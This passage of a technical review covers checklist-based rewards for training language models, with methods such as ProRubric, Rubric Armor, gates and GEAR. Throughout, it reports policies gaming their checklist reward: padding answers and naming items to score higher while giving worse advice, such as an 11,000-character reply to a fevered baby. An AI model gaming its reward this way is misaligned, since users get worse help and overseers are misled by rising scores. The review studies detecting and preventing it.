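Stopping training at peak quality requires a way to detect the peak. At about 20 times the training judge's price per token, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every response.

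Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no judge. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt with the checklist included, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses become when the checklist is removed. This *self-internalization gap* shrinks as the policy learns to meet the checklists' criteria without seeing them. In each run, the gap followed the panel's checklist score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score kept rising, so it didn't show that the panel's score had peaked.

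The test can only detect that the policy has stopped getting closer to the checklist. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when rating without the checklist.

### Repairing the checklist

One way to find where a checklist needs new or better criteria is to test it before training with bad responses written to pass it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a bad response meant to pass every criterion. If the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect, another model revises the checklist. The revision is kept only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. This can repeat for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original checklist requires only the capital of France,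 so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the checklist is revised to catch the error.

Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired checklists picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired checklists and 74.0% for the best rival method, Zhang and colleagues' refinement with strong responses. The number of criteria hardly changed, rising from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain did not come from longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote ordinary responses instead of bad ones.

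Policies trained on the repaired checklists had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival. For Qwen3-4B, the lead over the best rival was only 0.3 points. The length adjustment makes it less likely that padding explains the gains, but the results are indirect evidence about reward hacking because the researchers did not track whether reward and quality diverged during training.

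A policy in training may discover faults that an attacker missed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria as training proceeds. At each step, a model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, lists differences that the checklist does not cover, and turns them into about eight weighted criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over training on fixed checklists written by people.

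The argument for the method assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the checklist. Under this assumption, the error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria, so finding those with the largest weights reduces the possible error most. The assumption leaves out interactions between criteria, such as when a treatment plan helps only if the diagnosis is right.

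*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions and write long reports, also uses criteria that evolve during training. According to Chen and colleagues, it generates negative rules against new forms of hacking as they appear. The checklists Mahmoud and colleagues studied had few absence criteria of this kind. Shan and Shao warn that updating criteria can create feedback loops, and that criteria can drift when they change together with the policy.

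### No direct comparison of the two rewards

No published experiment appears to measure whether a policy exploits a holistic score faster than a checklist. Gao and colleagues tracked the decline in quality under reward models, and Wang tracked it under a holistic judge. Mahmoud and colleagues studied only checklists, as did *Rubric Dropout*. The studies' policies, judges and amounts of training differ too much for their curves to be compared.

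Rezaei and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of the two rewards. They trained one policy on a judge's plain rating and others on fixed or growing checklists, and the growing checklists did best. But they used fixed checklists to score these policies on other prompts, which favors a checklist reward, and they did not measure exploitation. A fair test would use the same starting policy and the same judge for both rewards, and compare the results at equal distances from that policy. People would have to rate the responses without seeing the checklist, because a checklist score would favor the checklist reward and a model's overall rating might favor the holistic one.

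## Keeping the criteria and changing how they combine

The repairs described so far rewrite a checklist or leave out parts of it, but they still add up the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead tested keeping every criterion word for word and changing only how the verdicts are combined into a reward.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, and repeated each run three times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, then graded the policies' answers to HealthBench prompts in two ways. *Coverage* is the usual HealthBench score. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that came from practicing physicians and were never used in training. These criteria test whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

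With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average response grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that message. One of them is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

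Judges that saw no criteria also preferred the untrained model, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where its preference was consistent, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%. Stopping early would have helped only partly, because when the researchers repeated the training and saved more checkpoints, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

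### The same criteria under different rules

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Checklist-guided overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

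Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the sum had lost. The checklist-guided overall score recovered 10.7 points, or 38% of the loss. Neither change lowered coverage, so the sum did worse even on the kind of test it most resembles.

Changing the weights of the criteria did not improve appropriateness, which stayed at about 25. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicate criteria and formatting criteria, and turned criteria that rewarded needless tests into small penalties. They tested only one set of weights, but it is the kind of adjustment a sensible developer would try first.

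Length does not fully explain the difference in scores between the policies trained with the sum and with ProRubric. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but did not restore appropriateness. The ProRubric policy scored almost ten points higher even though its answers were longer than these shortened ones (9,800 characters against 6,800). When both policies were limited to 2,048 tokens, a judge without criteria preferred the ProRubric policy's answer in 83% of the pairs it decided. Length may still account for much of the gap between the trained policies and the untrained model, since every trained policy in the table wrote more than twice as much.

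For the policy trained on the sum, a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to nearly stop learning. At a strength of 0.01, the policy scored 27.9 for appropriateness and lost most of its gain in coverage. At 0.04, it scored 49.3 for appropriateness, but its answers were close to the untrained model's. The penalty worked much better for the policy trained with ProRubric. At 0.01, that policy scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, losing less appropriateness relative to its gain in coverage than any policy in the table.

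The prompts and checklists were not harmful in themselves. The researchers also fine-tuned the model to imitate responses released with the same dataset, each chosen from six candidates for having the highest checklist score, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. This is weaker evidence than the other controls, because those responses may have been better than anything the model could write.

The size of the collapse depends on the judge. When the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, it fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and the unedited groups scored 22.4, slightly above ProRubric's 20.3. The third judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had written ProRubric's groups, so its grades could favor ProRubric, but appropriateness changed by less than two points in a run with groups from another model. All three judges scored the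 sum below the alternatives, but they differed on which alternative was best.

### What a criterion is worth inside a group

ProRubric divides a checklist into two to five groups. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, where complying with a pitfall means avoiding it. Let $I_k$ be the criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. The reward is

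$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds. If the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the gain in expected reward from a small increase in $p_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\, j\neq i} p_j$$

Under a weighted sum, this gain is the criterion's share of the total weight, whatever else the response contains. In a group, it also depends on how likely the policy is to meet all the other criteria.

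Three criteria from the bicarbonate checklist could form a group with a weight of 14 out of 23. Suppose the policy usually applies the formula and explains the partial correction but rarely recommends the right dose. The last two columns give the increase in expected reward per unit of added probability.

| Criterion | Weight | Chance of meeting it | Gain under a sum | Gain in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
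| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The group doubles the gain from improving the dose and roughly halves the gain from improving the formula. If the policy never gave the right dose, improving on the other two criteria would add no reward.

Grouping does not guarantee the right ranking. The invented response with the wrong dose, which met every other criterion, now scores 9/23 instead of 18/23. But the bare reply with the right dose scores 0 instead of 5/23, because it lacks the formula and the explanation. The gap between them is narrower, but the response with the wrong dose still scores higher.

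In the experiment, the judge read all the criteria in a group, with an instruction that every one must hold, and returned a single verdict for the group. No program multiplied separate verdicts, so the judge did part of the combining that the formula describes, as it does in a checklist-guided overall score. Strictness does not seem to explain the improvement, because giving each ProRubric group partial credit on a four-level scale left appropriateness almost unchanged, at 36.3.

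### Failure clauses

Requiring several criteria together does not penalize faults that no criterion covers. ProRubric therefore has a model rewrite each group of criteria as a short paragraph that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the group earns nothing however good the rest is. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model condensed 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognizing an emergency fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent, and the group on possible causes fails if the response lists only harmless ones.

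The researchers checked the effect before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical prompts. The table shows how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Unedited groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
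| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer could drop its most important advice, mention one more item and score higher. A developer can run this kind of test before training a policy. It also shows a weakness of ProRubric, which still takes off only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice. This may be because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group and so had no credit to lose.

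Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. In the car-accident example, some clauses also require more material. One group fails unless the response mentions CT scans of both regions, and another fails if the response ends without a summary. These clauses may be one reason the policy's answers stayed long.

ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. With an 8B policy, ProRubric reached 45.8, down from 62.5 before training. When judging without criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the 4B ProRubric policy to the untrained model in two thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to summing across groups, which still rewards adding material to complete one more group.

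Missing criteria also explain part of the loss. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, almost as much as with grouping. With the same addition, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the checklist-guided overall score reached 44.1. The added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so part of the gain comes from that overlap. The result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that gaps in the checklist cause harm, alongside the effect of the weighted sum.

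### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers trained separate policies for three other subjects and graded all four on general criteria, such as putting the main request first and including only material that helps. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
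| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the unedited criteria or using an overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Many science criteria require a full derivation, and the researchers suggest that evaluating several of these at once overloads the judge. ProRubric also rewrites the criteria, so its gain in science does not isolate the effect of how they are combined.

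Medicine probably suffered most because its criteria were the easiest to satisfy by mentioning an item. Doing so raised the medical reward by 7.3 points but left the science reward unchanged for 195 of 300 answers. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in all four subjects, by 10.8 to 22.7 points.

Judges sometimes preferred answers that were less appropriate. In dialogue, both judges without criteria preferred the policy trained on the sum to the untrained model. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained policy, while GPT-5.6 Luna usually preferred the untrained model, apparently because they valued completeness differently. The sum also scored slightly higher than ProRubric on ResearchQA (62.9 against 61.1), where wide coverage is the aim. Nobody has explained why writing improved under both rewards.

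### Gates on essential criteria

A more direct way to prevent compensation is to give no credit when a response fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and receives a score from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two essential criteria earn only partial credit. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum.

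On the bicarbonate question, a gate on the dose alone would rank the two answers correctly, giving the long one 0 and the bare one 5/23. But the checklist also labels the formula as essential, and a gate on both criteria would give both answers 0. How well a gate works therefore depends on which criteria are labeled essential, and in most systems a model chooses those criteria.

Across three training datasets, training with the full gated system gave an average accuracy on 15 benchmarks 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than rewarding the final answer alone. The system also checks many criteria with short programs and spreads out bunched scores, and the comparison did not include an ungated sum, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the gate.

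*AdvancedIF* (2025) compares a sum with the strictest gate, which treats every criterion as essential. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using as the reward either the share of criteria met or an all-or-nothing score of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. The model met every criterion on 58.1% of test prompts after training with the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 53.6% after training with the share reward and 51.4% before training. The test favors the all-or-nothing reward because it counts only perfect responses. The share reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns (64.4% against 56.4%) but much worse on complex single requests (49.8% against 66.4%).

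Some systems limit the gate to part of the score. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, breaking a strict criterion penalizes one whole dimension of the score, and a weighted average then combines the dimensions. Programs check all but one type of criterion, so a judge's errors have fewer chances to trigger the penalty.

### Letting one criterion depend on another

A gate applies to the whole response, but many dependencies are narrower. A treatment plan is useful only if the diagnosis is right, while a clear layout may be useful either way. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, describe a method called GEAR in which a model draws these dependencies as a graph before training. The judge still scores each criterion separately, with a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. GEAR then lowers the score of any criterion whose prerequisites the response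 probably fails:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of prerequisites for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s credit that remains if prerequisite $j$ fails. $\lambda_{ji}$ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ does not apply without $j$. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

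Suppose a correct diagnosis is a strong prerequisite for a treatment plan, and the judge scores the plan 0.9. The plan's score becomes 0.83 if the diagnosis scores 0.9, but drops to 0.25 if the diagnosis scores 0.1. If the judge is unsure and scores the diagnosis 0.4, the plan still gets 0.47, whereas a hard cutoff at 0.5 on the diagnosis score would reduce it to zero.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with the same criteria and judge, changing only how the criteria were combined. The table shows averages across tests of medical conversation, writing and legal reasoning, with three training runs for each result.

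| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gates used the same graph as GEAR but did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because some verdicts were wrong. Where human annotators found that the prerequisite held, the hard gates kept 23% of the dependent criterion's credit, while GEAR kept 65%. Strict groups may have worked in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* because the judge considered each group as a whole, so a program did not turn one mistaken verdict into a zero.

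GEAR's gain depends on having the right graph. On the medical test, GEAR scored 62.9, but randomly rearranging the graph's links lowered the score to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. Writing each prerequisite into the criterion that depends on it achieved more than half of GEAR's gain without changing the formula. Averaged over both policies, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

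In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties. They judged how well the responses fit the rubrics, so the result does not show that GEAR's responses were more accurate.

GEAR can reduce credit but cannot turn it into a penalty. In the earlier example, a treatment plan for the wrong illness was worth −1 to the patient. The graph removes the reward for adding such a plan but does not penalize the response for including it.

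### Comparing responses in pairs

The judge can also compare two responses on each criterion instead of grading each response separately. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the important differences between two responses, then writes weighted criteria about those differences. It gives each criterion a verdict from −2 to 2, depending on which response is better and by how much. A formula then takes the weighted average of the verdicts.

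This is still a sum, so strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, but unlike yes-or-no verdicts, these verdicts record how large a difference is. To limit the number of comparisons during training, the system picks one response at random from each GRPO group and compares the others with it.

Jia and colleagues trained copies of a 235-billion-parameter policy on three rewards. The average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with an ordinary reward model, 69.4 when a judge graded responses one at a time with criteria, and 71.3 when the judge compared responses in pairs. Most of the 1.9-point gain from comparing pairs came from two benchmarks, one of following many instructions at once and one of judging other models' writing. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model scored highest on a test of emotional intelligence. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took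 45% of the time in each training step.

A judge could also use the criteria to reach one overall choice between the responses. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) does this when it evaluates pairs. In a single call, the judge marks both responses on every criterion, says which is better on each, and then names an overall winner. No formula computes the winner from the verdicts on each criterion, so the judge can let one decisive criterion determine it.

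### Sparse rewards, single errors and harder audits

All-or-nothing rewards often give every response in a group the same score, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. Suppose a policy has a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, independently, and writes eight responses. If credit requires meeting three criteria, all eight responses get the same score only 3% of the time. If it requires meeting seven, they do so 50% of the time. When ProRubric merged a whole checklist into one group of criteria, every response got the same reward in 63% to 66% of the response groups. Appropriateness was as good as with several groups of criteria (36.9), but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

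*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) describes the same problem with a 0–1 reward for the final result and finds that adding up separate criteria gives a steadier signal. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) points out that any single number per response also fails to show the policy which constraint it broke.

Strict rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. When a response meets all seven criteria, one wrong verdict lowers a plain count by a seventh, but it removes all the credit for a group in which all seven must hold. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of criteria but got every criterion right on only 87.3% of responses, with about three criteria each. If errors were independent, a judge with 95% accuracy on each criterion would recognize a response that meets all seven criteria only 70% of the time, and one that meets all 30 only 21% of the time.

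A checklist-guided overall score partly avoids both problems, because it has ten levels and no single verdict determines it. But a 6 out of 10 does not show whether the response lost points for the dose or the layout, or whether the judge used the checklist at all. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace false credit to particular criteria only because the judge had recorded a verdict on each. Asking for those verdicts alongside the overall score would help, although they might not be the real reasons for the score. ProRubric falls in between, with two to five verdicts to inspect, while GEAR keeps every verdict and adds a graph that people can check. Two annotators examined 180 of the graph's links and found 92% valid, but they did not look for dependencies the graph had missed.
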